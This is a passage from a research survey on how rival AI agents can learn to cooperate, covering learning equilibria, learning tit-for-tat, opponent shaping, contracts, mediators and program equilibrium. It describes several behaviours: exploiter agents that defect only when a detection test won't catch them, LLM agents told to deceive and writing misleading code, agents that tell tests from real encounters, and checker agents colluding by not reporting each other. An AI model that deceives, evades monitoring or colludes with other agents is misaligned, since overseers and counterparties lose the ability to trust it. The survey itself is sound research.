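### Learning rules that neither side gains by changing

Researchers who study learning in games usually give every player the same learning rule. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, object that this makes sense for models of people, who are all built alike, but not for agents from different designers. They treat each designer's choice of learning algorithm as a move in a game. Two algorithms, σ_A and σ_B, form a learning equilibrium if neither designer can gain by switching to any other algorithm σ′:

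V_A(σ′, σ_B) ≤ V_A(σ_A, σ_B)

V_B(σ_A, σ′) ≤ V_B(σ_A, σ_B)

V is the average payoff per round over a very long game. The agents don't know the payoffs at first, so both conditions must hold for every possible payoff table. If two principals agree on such a pair of algorithms, they have much less need for proof, because neither gains by secretly using a different one.

Brafman and Tennenholtz constructed a pair like this for agents that can see each other's actions and payoffs:

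1. The agents play every combination of actions once. With k actions each, this takes k² rounds, or four in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
2. Both agents now know the whole payoff table. They compute the same Nash equilibrium and play it from then on.
3. If one agent departs from this plan, the other gives up its own payoff and tries to make the deviator's as low as possible. If it hasn't seen the whole table yet, it assumes that any untried combination would leave the deviator with nothing. It therefore soon tries those combinations and finds out what they really pay.

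In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium in step 2 is mutual defection. A second version of the algorithm aims for the highest total payoff, and has one agent pay the other if needed to make both better off than they could be alone. With this version, both agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and each gets −1. An agent that defects gains one point immediately but loses at least one point in every later round.

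Software faults could also make an honest agent temporarily depart from the plan. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006) presents algorithms that recover from such failures if the failures last only a finite time.

### Why the agents must see each other's payoffs

Brafman and Tennenholtz also proved that a learning equilibrium of this kind may not exist when an agent can see the other's actions but not its payoffs. They use two games that look identical to A:

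| Actions | A's payoff in both games | B's payoff in game 1 | B's payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A top, B left | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| A top, B right | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| A bottom, B left | 5 | −100 | 11 |
| A bottom, B right | 1 | 500 | 10 |

In game 1, B's dominant action is right, and A's best reply is bottom. In game 2, B's dominant action is left, and A's best reply is top, so A gets 6 and B gets 9. But in game 2, B can behave exactly as it would in game 1. A can't tell the two games apart and learns to play bottom, which raises B's payoff to 10 and cuts A's to 1.

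Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, consider agents that see only their own actions and payoffs. Some algorithms lead such agents to the highest total payoff in a broad class of games if every agent uses them. Shah and Marden prove that for any such algorithm, there is a game in which some agent gains by switching to a different algorithm.

Their proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 0.5 each for mutual cooperation and 0.2 each for mutual defection. A player who defects alone gets 0.8 and the other gets 0. A uses the agreed algorithm but feeds it false payoffs:

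| A's true payoff | Payoff that A's algorithm receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 |

The algorithm now computes a total of 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52 for mutual cooperation and 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 for the outcome where only A defects. The agents therefore settle on the second outcome, and A gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. Firms in the earlier market example misinformed their own agents about costs in much the same way.

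A can sometimes get this result without falsifying any payoff. In one well-studied algorithm, a setting called b controls how strongly a low payoff discourages an agent from settling on an action. If A's b is twice B's, the agents end up maximising twice A's payoff plus B's. On this weighted sum, mutual cooperation scores 1.5 and A defecting alone scores 1.6. An inspector who confirmed A's reward and the name of its algorithm, but not the value of b, would miss the change.

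How much an agent can gain by abandoning its learning algorithm varies widely. In *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024) measure this as the ratio of the most an agent could earn by abandoning an algorithm to what it earns by following it. For two popular algorithms, fictitious play and regret matching, this ratio has no upper limit across games. Bajaj and colleagues built two alternatives that an agent gains nothing by abandoning, under mild assumptions. But when agents can't observe everything they need to, in some games no algorithm keeps the ratio within a fixed limit.

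In some repeated games, rival agents can cooperate without proof of each other's training if each can see what the other does and what it actually earns. In a commercial negotiation, they usually can't see each other's actual earnings.

### Learning tit-for-tat

Trying every combination of actions is impractical for agents that face thousands of different situations. In June 2020, Clifton and Riché's *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* introduced learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), which adapts the idea to agents that learn gradually, as neural networks do.

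The principals first choose a welfare function, a formula that scores how good an outcome is for both sides together, such as the sum of their payoffs. Their agents then play in long blocks. At the start of each block, an agent improves its estimate of the policy that maximises welfare, then plays that policy for the rest of the block. If one agent departs from the cooperative algorithm, the other spends the next block learning and playing a policy that punishes it, then returns to cooperating.

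Clifton and Riché proved that two such algorithms form a learning equilibrium, and that the agents reach a policy that is at least locally optimal for joint welfare. But the proof assumes that each agent can verify whether the other's actions follow from the cooperative algorithm, which is the assurance rivals lack. It also assumes that the effects of early events fade over time, which Clifton and Riché call unrealistic. This assumption fails, for example, if a company goes bankrupt after one bad deal and cannot recover in the next block.

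Without verification, an L-TFT agent must rely on a statistical test. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, October 2020) gives a fuller version of this test. The agent trains a cooperative policy on the sum of both agents' rewards and a punishing policy on the negative of the other agent's reward. It also maintains two models of the other agent. The cooperative model predicts what the other agent would do if it were using the same cooperative learning algorithm, and the model's only unknown is how often the other agent tries actions at random. The flexible model is a network that learns to predict the other agent's actual actions.

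After each episode of 20 rounds, the agent compares the two models by the average log probability each gave to the other agent's recent actions. It checks whether a difference could be due to chance by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the same records, with repeats allowed. If the flexible model does better in more than a fraction q of the samples, the agent punishes for one episode.

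Suppose the cooperative model predicts that the other agent will cooperate 95% of the time, but that agent cooperated in only 15 of the last 20 rounds. The flexible model now predicts 75%. In a simplified version of the test that redraws these 20 rounds, the flexible model fits better whenever the new sample contains at least three defections, which happens about 91% of the time. An agent would therefore punish if its threshold q were 0.75, but not if it were 0.95. A high q makes false accusations rarer but leaves more room for cheating.

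### How well the test works

Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same average payoffs as in the table at the start of this report, and in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets one point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Both do best over time if each collects only coins of its own colour.

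With q = 0.95, pairs of L-TFT agents learned to cooperate in both games. L-TFT punished a naive learner, but its own payoffs were low too, because punishing also lowers the punisher's payoff. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that runs L-TFT's test on its own behaviour and defects only when it predicts that the test won't detect the defection. Even when the exploiter had the correct value of q, it eventually cooperated.

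These results took a fair amount of tuning. In the Coin Game, several paths to a coin may be equally short, and the test could treat a cooperative agent as a defector if it took a different path from the one the other agent's model predicted. Clifton and Riché dealt with this by encouraging more random behaviour in one version and treating nearly equal options as equal in the other. They could adjust both agents until the false alarms stopped, which rivals who keep their agents private could not easily do.

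In practice, an exploiter would have to guess q. Clifton and Riché therefore set up a learning game in which A chooses q for its L-TFT agent, and B chooses either an L-TFT agent with its own q or an exploiter that expects a particular q. The agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 4,000 rounds. These are some of the average payoffs per round (A's comes first):

| | B uses L-TFT, q = 0.55 | B uses L-TFT, q = 0.95 | B uses an exploiter that expects q = 0.95 |
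|---|---|---|---|
| **A uses q = 0.55** | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.98, −1.38 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| **A uses q = 0.95** | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

In the equilibrium of this game, A uses q = 0.95 with 88% probability and q = 0.55 otherwise. B uses L-TFT at q = 0.55 with 88% probability and the exploiter from the table otherwise. A averages −1.23 and B averages −1.08, both worse than the −1 from full cooperation but much better than the −2 from mutual defection.

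If A uses q = 0.95, the exploiter earns −0.98, while an L-TFT agent with the same q as A earns −1.11. The gap is too small to show that cheating helps, since the averages come from ten runs and have standard errors of up to 0.1. The exploiter earns only −1.81 if it guesses wrong and A uses q = 0.55, so A should keep its q secret.

By the last ten episodes, every pairing in this learning game averaged about −1 per round. The losses came earlier, while the agents were still learning, so they matter most in short relationships. B could choose from only six agents, and a cleverer exploiter might do better than any of them.

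### What L-TFT still requires rivals to agree on

With L-TFT, an agent observes its opponent instead of requiring proof of its training, but the principals must still agree about training beforehand. The cooperative model works because the agent knows which learning algorithm a cooperative opponent would use. In the June version, the agent could also estimate the opponent's learning rate. A company that sincerely trained a cooperative agent by another method might still fail the test.

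The principals also need the same welfare function. In Trust-and-Split, where a coin is worth ten to one agent and one to the other, an agent that maximises the total gives each coin to whoever values it more. An agent that tries to equalise the payoffs in every round would divide the coins differently. Each agent could then mistake the other for a defector.

Clifton and Riché say that perhaps their most restrictive assumption is that the agents know each other's rewards. Suppose B claims to get 2 points for defecting against a cooperator when it really gets 0. The payoffs when only B defects then appear to total −3 + 2 = −1, which is better than the total of −2 from mutual cooperation, so L-TFT would train A's agent to cooperate while B's defects. A would probably notice this lie, because A gets −3 when it could get −2 by defecting. In a game with more possible outcomes, B could choose a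 lie that left A slightly better off than with no agreement.

The agents also announce when they are punishing. While an L-TFT agent receives such an announcement, it doesn't punish in return or update its two models of the other agent. As described, the algorithm doesn't check whether the announcement is justified, so a dishonest agent might defect and announce it as punishment.

Without these announcements, two agents that judge each other's intentions can get stuck in retaliation. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies agents that sometimes take an action they didn't intend. Against tit-for-tat, which doesn't form beliefs about its opponent, such a mistake causes only a temporary disturbance. When both agents infer intentions, one may take an accident for hostility and retaliate. The other correctly sees the retaliation as hostile and retaliates too. Better inference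 doesn't solve this, because after the first mistake both agents are right about each other.

### Shaping a rival by trial and error

L-TFT uses its model of the rival to decide when to punish, while LOLA with opponent modelling uses a similar model to influence what the rival learns. It estimates the policy from the rival's past actions and uses the estimate in the LOLA formula. The rival therefore doesn't have to disclose its parameters, but LOLA's other assumptions still apply.

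Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), a 2022 method by Lu and colleagues, works without the formula. Garcia Segura and colleagues explain that it treats a series of episodes as one long game. An inner agent plays each episode, and the rival updates its policy between episodes. An outer agent chooses the inner agent's policy and learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward over the whole series. A successor called Shaper uses a single recurrent network, whose memory carries over from one episode to the next.

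The language-model shaper described earlier came from ShapeLLM, Garcia Segura and colleagues' method. Both players used a two-billion-parameter Google model and gave each action as a single token. The naive learner saw only the previous round. The shaper also saw how often each combination of actions had occurred so far, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3", which helped it track how the naive learner changed between episodes.

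The researchers trained pairs of agents on several games, including Chicken, where each player wants the other to swerve but both lose badly if neither does. The average rewards per round after training were as follows:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
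| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with an extra reward for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 when both defect, so the shaper's opponent would have earned ten times as much by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, then less often but enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally almost never. It had similar success against opponents that initially cooperated 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

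In the Stag Hunt, the shaper's interests matched its opponent's, and both did much better. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on the worse equilibrium, but every pair with a shaper reached the better one. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers gave the shaper extra reward for mutual cooperation, and it taught the selfish learner to cooperate. The shaper's 5.88 includes this extra reward, so its principal did about as well as the other side. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs. That moved the equilibrium to an outcome where the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects, which is also the weakness of w = 1 when only one side adopts it.

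A shaper doesn't need proof of its opponent's training, but it does need to practise on an opponent that learns in a similar way. These experiments used one small model and two-action games. They paired shapers with naive learners, so they leave open what happens when both principals train shapers.

### Agents that adapt within a game

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google, February 2026) reports that agents with selfish rewards can end up cooperating even when nobody tells them what kind of opponent they face or how it learns.

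They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 100 rounds per game. The payoffs are those from the start of this report plus two points each, so mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 point and mutual defection gives 0. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, as in Foerster and colleagues' experiments, and the researchers drew all five at random between 0 and 1.

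The agents were small recurrent networks that could use the whole history of a game. Weis and colleagues trained them either with a standard actor-critic method or with Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which trains a network to predict how games will continue. A PPI agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours actions that lead to good results. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

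The researchers then took the process apart to see why it worked.

The agents first trained only against random fixed strategies. They learned to recognise during a game how the opponent was playing and to switch to the best reply. They did this through in-context learning, which means adapting without any change to their weights.

**Extorting an agent that adapts.** Next, they froze one of these agents and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means cooperating just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other side. For example, suppose A cooperates 60% of the time after B cooperates and never after B defects. If B always cooperates, it averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, which is more than the 0 it would get by always defecting. A averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

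Finally, the researchers trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pressured the other to cooperate more, first within a game and then through changes to their weights. The example shows why this can happen. If both agents reciprocate cooperation 60% of the time and never forgive a defection, cooperation soon dies out and both get 0. An agent that cooperates one more time loses one point but has a 60% chance of a cooperative reply worth two.

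In the full experiment, these steps happen together. Random strategies keep the agents adaptable, which makes them open to extortion, and their attempts to extort each other push them towards cooperation. The last step was less reliable with actor-critic training. Some pairs of extorting agents cooperated at first but later went back to defecting, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

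Cooperation disappeared when the researchers trained the agents only against another learning agent, without the random strategies. For PPI agents, they also replaced the initial training data with random actions, so the change in opponents may not explain the whole effect. The actor-critic result doesn't have this complication. Piche and colleagues found a similar effect in an item-splitting experiment, where agents became greedy when they no longer trained against older copies of themselves.

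### Does knowing the opponent prevent cooperation?

Weis and colleagues also tried identifying the opponent at the start of each game. The agent received the exact probabilities that its opponent would cooperate if the opponent was a fixed strategy, but only zeros if it was another learning agent. The agents again ended in mutual defection.

The experiment doesn't test whether rivals should avoid learning about each other's training. The row of zeros showed that the opponent was a learning agent, but not its reward, its learning rule or any commitment by its principal. A proof that B had trained with w = 1 would provide very different information.

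The likely explanation is that the labels let an agent treat its two kinds of opponents separately. Against a labelled fixed strategy, it could look up the best reply instead of working it out during the game, so it had little reason to become adaptable. Without adaptable agents, there was nobody to extort. Its games against other learning agents then resembled training without fixed strategies, which also ended in defection.

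The result matters to principals who plan to use this kind of training, because agents that are given information about opponents during training may not learn to adapt. A proof that a principal checks after training wouldn't have this effect.

### Would a principal gain by training differently?

Each principal has to choose whether to train its agent against the mixture of opponents. Weis and colleagues trained every learning agent this way, but rivals would choose to do so only if it served their own interests. Brown and colleagues say researchers have relatively neglected the question of whether learning algorithms in general serve the interests of those who choose them.

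Suppose A trains with the mixture and B trains an agent to defect. Weis and colleagues' agents mostly defected once they recognised a fixed opponent that didn't reciprocate. If A's agent cooperated for five rounds before doing so, A would score five points less over the 100 rounds than if it had defected from the start. An agent trained with w = 1 would keep cooperating and lose 100 points. Against the agent trained with the mixture, B would get little more than 0 points per round for most of the game, when it could have had 1. Training an agent to defect is therefore a poor choice for B, and A can adopt the mixture without first seeing proof that B has done so.

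Extortion is a more serious threat. In the experiment with a frozen opponent, the PPI extorter earned about 0.9 per round and the actor-critic extorter about 1.25, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Weis and colleagues suggest that either the PPI opponent was harder to exploit or actor-critic training produced a more effective extorter. If B could earn 1.25 against A's finished agent, training with the mixture would not be a learning equilibrium.

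These figures come from opponents that had trained only against fixed strategies. An agent that has finished the full training has also faced learning agents that tried to extort it, so it might resist better. A direct test would be to freeze such an agent and train a new one to earn as much as possible against it. To train an agent this way, B would also need A's agent, a good imitation of it, or very many games against it.

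Weis and colleagues' agents learned alongside each other, whereas rival companies would probably train their agents separately, each using its own agents as partners. Two agents from separate training runs may have learned different signs of willingness to cooperate, and either could mistake the other for an opponent that doesn't reciprocate. Weis and colleagues hope their approach will extend to large language models, which already learn in context and train on very varied data, but their evidence comes from small networks playing a single game.

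## Can commitments to actions, contracts or code take the place of commitments about training?

Rivals could make commitments about their agents' actions instead of their training. An unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the other agent's best reply is to defect. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a conditional commitment, such as a promise to cooperate if the other side does, is enough to solve the problem. But someone has to enforce such a promise, and it covers only the actions it specifies.

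### Paying for actions

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, add contracts to multi-agent learning. One agent proposes a rule that moves reward between the agents depending on what they do, and the rule takes effect only if every agent accepts it. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector pays the other player 1.5 points, which changes the payoffs to these (A's comes first):

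| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **A defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Any fine above 1 makes cooperation the dominant action, even for a selfish agent. With a fine of 2, A gets −1 by cooperating whatever B does, so A needs to know only that B can pay and that someone will notice a defection, not how B trained its agent.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can write detailed enough contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium reaches the highest possible total payoff. This requires either that a contract can depend on every agent's actions or that the next state of the game always reveals who deviated. They also assume that contracts are enforced. In their model, an accepted contract changes the agents' rewards directly, so no agent can break it.

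The experiments tested contracts in groups of two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans the river, a contract could reward an agent with up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste it removed, and the other agents split the cost of that payment. Agents can misjudge a contract before they have learned how everyone will behave under it. The training method therefore has them practise under randomly chosen contracts first, then holds their behaviour in the game fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept. In nearly all the harder games, this method did at least as well as training a single controller to maximise the group's total reward.

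### Handing the move to a mediator

The mediators described so far pass on signals or vouch for training, but the one in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) acts for any agent that agrees to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this mediator cooperates if both agents hand over their moves and defects if only one does. Handing over is never worse for A than playing for itself. A gets −1 instead of −2 if B also hands over, and −2 either way if B defects.

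The mediator in the experiments had to learn this policy. Both agents cooperated less than 1% of the time without a mediator. When they had one, they let it choose about 96% of their moves, and it cooperated about 98% of the time when both agents had handed over their move.

Larger groups are harder. Suppose three agents can each put one point into a pool, which doubles the points and shares them equally. If a mediator contributes whenever at least two agents have joined, the third does better by staying out. It gets 4/3 without contributing anything, compared with 1 if all three join. Ivanov and colleagues therefore also trained a constrained mediator, which has to make joining worthwhile. Its best policy when only two agents have joined is to contribute with a probability of 75%, because the outsider then gets 0.75 × 4/3 = 1 and gains nothing by staying out. The trained mediator came close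 to this, at 77%. Average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows:

| Agents | No mediator | Mediator that maximises its members' total | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

The result also depended on how long the agents committed for. In a repeated version with three agents, the constrained mediator achieved 0.478 when agents could withdraw after every round and 0.986 when they joined for ten rounds at a time.

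This method assumes only that the agents learn to choose what benefits them, whatever learning rule they use. But training the mediator requires every agent's observations and rewards. A principal might tilt the mediator's policy in its own favour by exaggerating its rewards, and a rival might bribe whoever runs the mediator.

### Agreeing on the next move

The Markov commitment game in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* has neither payments nor a mediator that chooses for the agents. Each step of the game has three stages:

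1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If everyone commits, the agents must carry out their proposals. If anyone refuses, each agent chooses its action freely.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A's agent can refuse whenever B's agent proposes to defect, and then defect. A gets −2 instead of −3, even if A knows nothing about B's training. The agents in the experiments learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, and to defect when there was no agreement. In a public goods game with two to ten agents, they agreed on the joint proposal more than 99% of the time.

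Information about the other agent's policy is still useful during training. The method, differentiable commitment learning, adjusts A's proposals according to how they change B's probability of committing. One version uses B's actual policy, and another estimates it from B's behaviour. Both reached cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the version that estimated B's policy fluctuated more on the way.

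Without payments, an agent won't commit to a step that only lowers its own reward. Christoffersen and colleagues note that in Cleanup, no agent would agree to clean the river for nothing. Longer agreements can sometimes solve this. In one test game, an agent could give up 1 point so that the other gained 2. No single step could benefit both, but agents that could commit to several steps at once learned to take turns, which earns each an average of half a point per step.

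The same experiments tested the other two methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both did worse than their inventors had reported. The contract method ended in mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to the lack of hand-written contract rules suited to the game. The constrained mediator didn't settle on either cooperation or defection, although the simpler mediator did fairly well. Both methods evidently depend on details of design and training, even in a small game.

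### Programs that read each other

Principals can also commit to code. In 2004, Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and chooses an action. Two programs form an equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's example, CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit CliqueBot, they cooperate in a single round and each gets −1. If A submits anything else, B's CliqueBot defects and A gets at most −2. Neither side has to trust the other, but each must be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. Two programs that always defect are also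 in equilibrium, so open code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts how Kalai and colleagues extended the idea in 2010 from programs to conditional commitments in general. Their commitment folk theorem concerns two-player games in which each player can make a conditional commitment or play without one. Every pair of payoffs that meets two conditions is the result of some equilibrium:

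- **Feasible:** the players can reach these payoffs on average by some mixture of the game's outcomes.
- **Individually rational:** each player gets at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself at least −2 by defecting. The theorem therefore covers mutual cooperation, but also much less equal outcomes. For example, if B always cooperates and A defects half the time, A averages −0.5 and B averages −2, which can also be an equilibrium.

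CliqueBot is brittle because it defects if the other program's text differs from its own at all, even by an extra space. Later researchers designed programs that look for a proof of what the other program will do. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", searches all proofs up to a certain length and cooperates only if one of them shows that the other program will cooperate with it. Since the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot.

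Two copies of DupocBot seem to face a circle, because each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate, and let □P mean that P has a proof. If a proof of P exists, both programs find it and cooperate, so □P implies P. Löb's theorem says that

□(□P → P) → □P

A system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A proof of cooperation therefore exists, and if the limit on proof length is high enough, both programs find it and cooperate.

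Small differences in design matter a great deal. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's default and cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two meet, DupocBot always defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and every proof into an equally long proof, so the two must play opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. A principal that submitted CupodBot, the more trusting program, would get −3.

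### Why a network's weights are harder to read

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* why this approach is hard to apply to neural networks. You can read a short program's conditions in its code, for example "if the other side defected, defect", but a network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers that mean little individually. Feeding one network's weights into another takes a lot of computation, and it is unclear how the second network should interpret them.

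Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. If an engineer reorders the units in one layer of a network and moves their connections with them, the weight file changes but the agent's actions don't. A layer of only ten units has more than 3.6 million possible orders, and a rule like CliqueBot's would treat each one as a different agent.

Readable code has limits too. Lin and colleagues point out that no general method can determine the behaviour of every possible program. A program could also call a neural network to make its decisions. The readable part would then reveal little, and a rival would again want to know how the principal trained the network.

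### Learners and language models with open code

Hutter tested whether learning agents can discover conditional cooperation when each can predict the other's decision. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma one round at a time and updated their parameters after each round. Each agent could respond to the other's predicted move, but had to act without a prediction at least once in a thousand times, because otherwise the two would keep predicting each other forever.

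Naive learners ended up defecting against each other. Agents using LOLA, which takes the other side's learning into account, cooperated almost every time when they assumed that the other learned about three times as fast as it did. Each then averaged 29.8 points, where full cooperation scores 30 and mutual defection scores 10. Naive learners that started out cooperating conditionally continued for a few hundred steps, then gradually stopped. Against an almost fair opponent, each does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, which gives the opponent a reason to defect.

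In Chicken, the results depended heavily on the learning rule, even though the agents could predict each other's decisions. A LOLA agent with an assumed rate of 3 averaged 33 points against one with a rate of 1, which averaged about 10. With a simplified version of the rule and high assumed rates, both agents often drove straight ahead, the worst outcome for both.

Language models can also write a readable program and let it play for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand such programs. The models were given 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.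 Programs that use randomness were harder to predict. Newer models would probably score higher.

The researchers then had agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, write programs for ten successive matches. Before each match, an agent could study its opponent's previous program, and the new programs could read each other during play. They told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

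The honest agents lost only a moderate amount to the others. The deceptive agents sometimes wrote code that seemed designed to mislead a reader. In a simulation where successful types spread, both honest and deceptive types could persist in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while simple payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. Open code therefore didn't remove the advantage of bad intentions in every game.

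If a rival can read a program and be sure that it is the one that will play, the rival doesn't need to know how the model that wrote it was trained. But this holds only until the model writes its next program. In the experiment, the agents' instructions strongly affected the kind of code they wrote, and training could have a similar effect.

### When commitment works too well

Contracts that raise the total payoff may leave one side with almost none of the gain. In the model of Christoffersen and colleagues, a single agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which can include a payment for signing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A could propose the fine for defection and also demand one point from B on signing. B would end up with −2, the same as without a contract, and A would get 0. If both sides could make proposals instead, the equilibria might no longer reach the highest total. Limits on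 payments can make the result fairer, but may also reduce the total.

*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent playing a professor recommended students to an agent playing a recruiter. The professor learned which students to praise and received an average payoff of 0.54, while the recruiter averaged 0.06. Adding contracts raised the professor's average slightly, to 0.55, but lowered the recruiter's to 0.02, which reduced their combined payoff.

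A party can also lose without anyone breaking a contract. A seller who knows which learning rule a buyer's agent uses can exploit the agent, as *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) shows for EXP3, a standard algorithm. The seller honours the contract for each sale, so making those contracts enforceable wouldn't prevent this, and the buyer's choice of learning rule still matters.

Hammond and colleagues warn that being better able to make commitments also helps those who make threats. For example, A could be the first to commit to extortion by submitting a program that cooperates only if B's program always does, and even then just often enough to make giving in worthwhile for B. If both sides submit such programs, neither meets the other's demand, and both get −2.

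Cooperation between the agents sometimes harms everyone else. In the earlier two-firm market, a contract that heavily fined any output above 1/8 would make customers pay the monopoly price. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but a smart contract would carry one out like any other agreement.

Firms may not need a contract to collude. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study firms that keep testing their beliefs about each other and experiment less when their profits are high. An outcome that leaves one firm with low profits doesn't last, because that firm keeps experimenting. If the firms are patient, remember enough and observe the market accurately, then under suitable settings of the learning rule, every firm earns profits above the competitive level in the long run. For identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily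 close to a monopoly's.

Duclaux and colleagues have a similar worry about AI agents whose job is to check each other's work. If each agent could report the other but both prefer to stay silent, cooperation means neither reports anything. In their experiments, agents that knew more about each other cooperated more. The designer of such a system may therefore want to limit what the agents can learn about each other, whereas rivals who want to trade honestly would want to learn more.

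### Conduct that nobody sees or foresees

A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues shows how much commitments to code depend on observation. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the player wants, committing to code achieves nothing. The pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. The same problem arises if B can only test A's agent from outside and the agent can tell a test from a real encounter.

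Contracts also can't deter behavior that nobody can detect. Suppose A's and B's agents negotiate the supply of a component. A contract can fine B for late delivery, and if the fine covers A's loss, A can ignore how B trained its agent to schedule deliveries. But B's agent also learns about A's costs during the talks and might use them in a deal with A's competitor. If nobody can detect this, A has to rely on how B's agent behaves when unobserved, and evidence about the agent's training could help A predict this.

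Contracts can also omit conduct that is easy to see, because nobody thought to mention it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that legal contracts are incomplete and expensive to enforce, while code may be impossible to inspect fully or may change after inspection. The Cleanup contract, for example, pays agents for each piece of waste they remove. If the agents could also pollute the river, a selfish one could earn more by dumping waste and collecting it again. An agent that had learned to value the others' welfare would have a reason not to do this, even though the contract allowed it. Its rivals could count on that only if its training carried over to a situation that neither the contract nor the training had covered.
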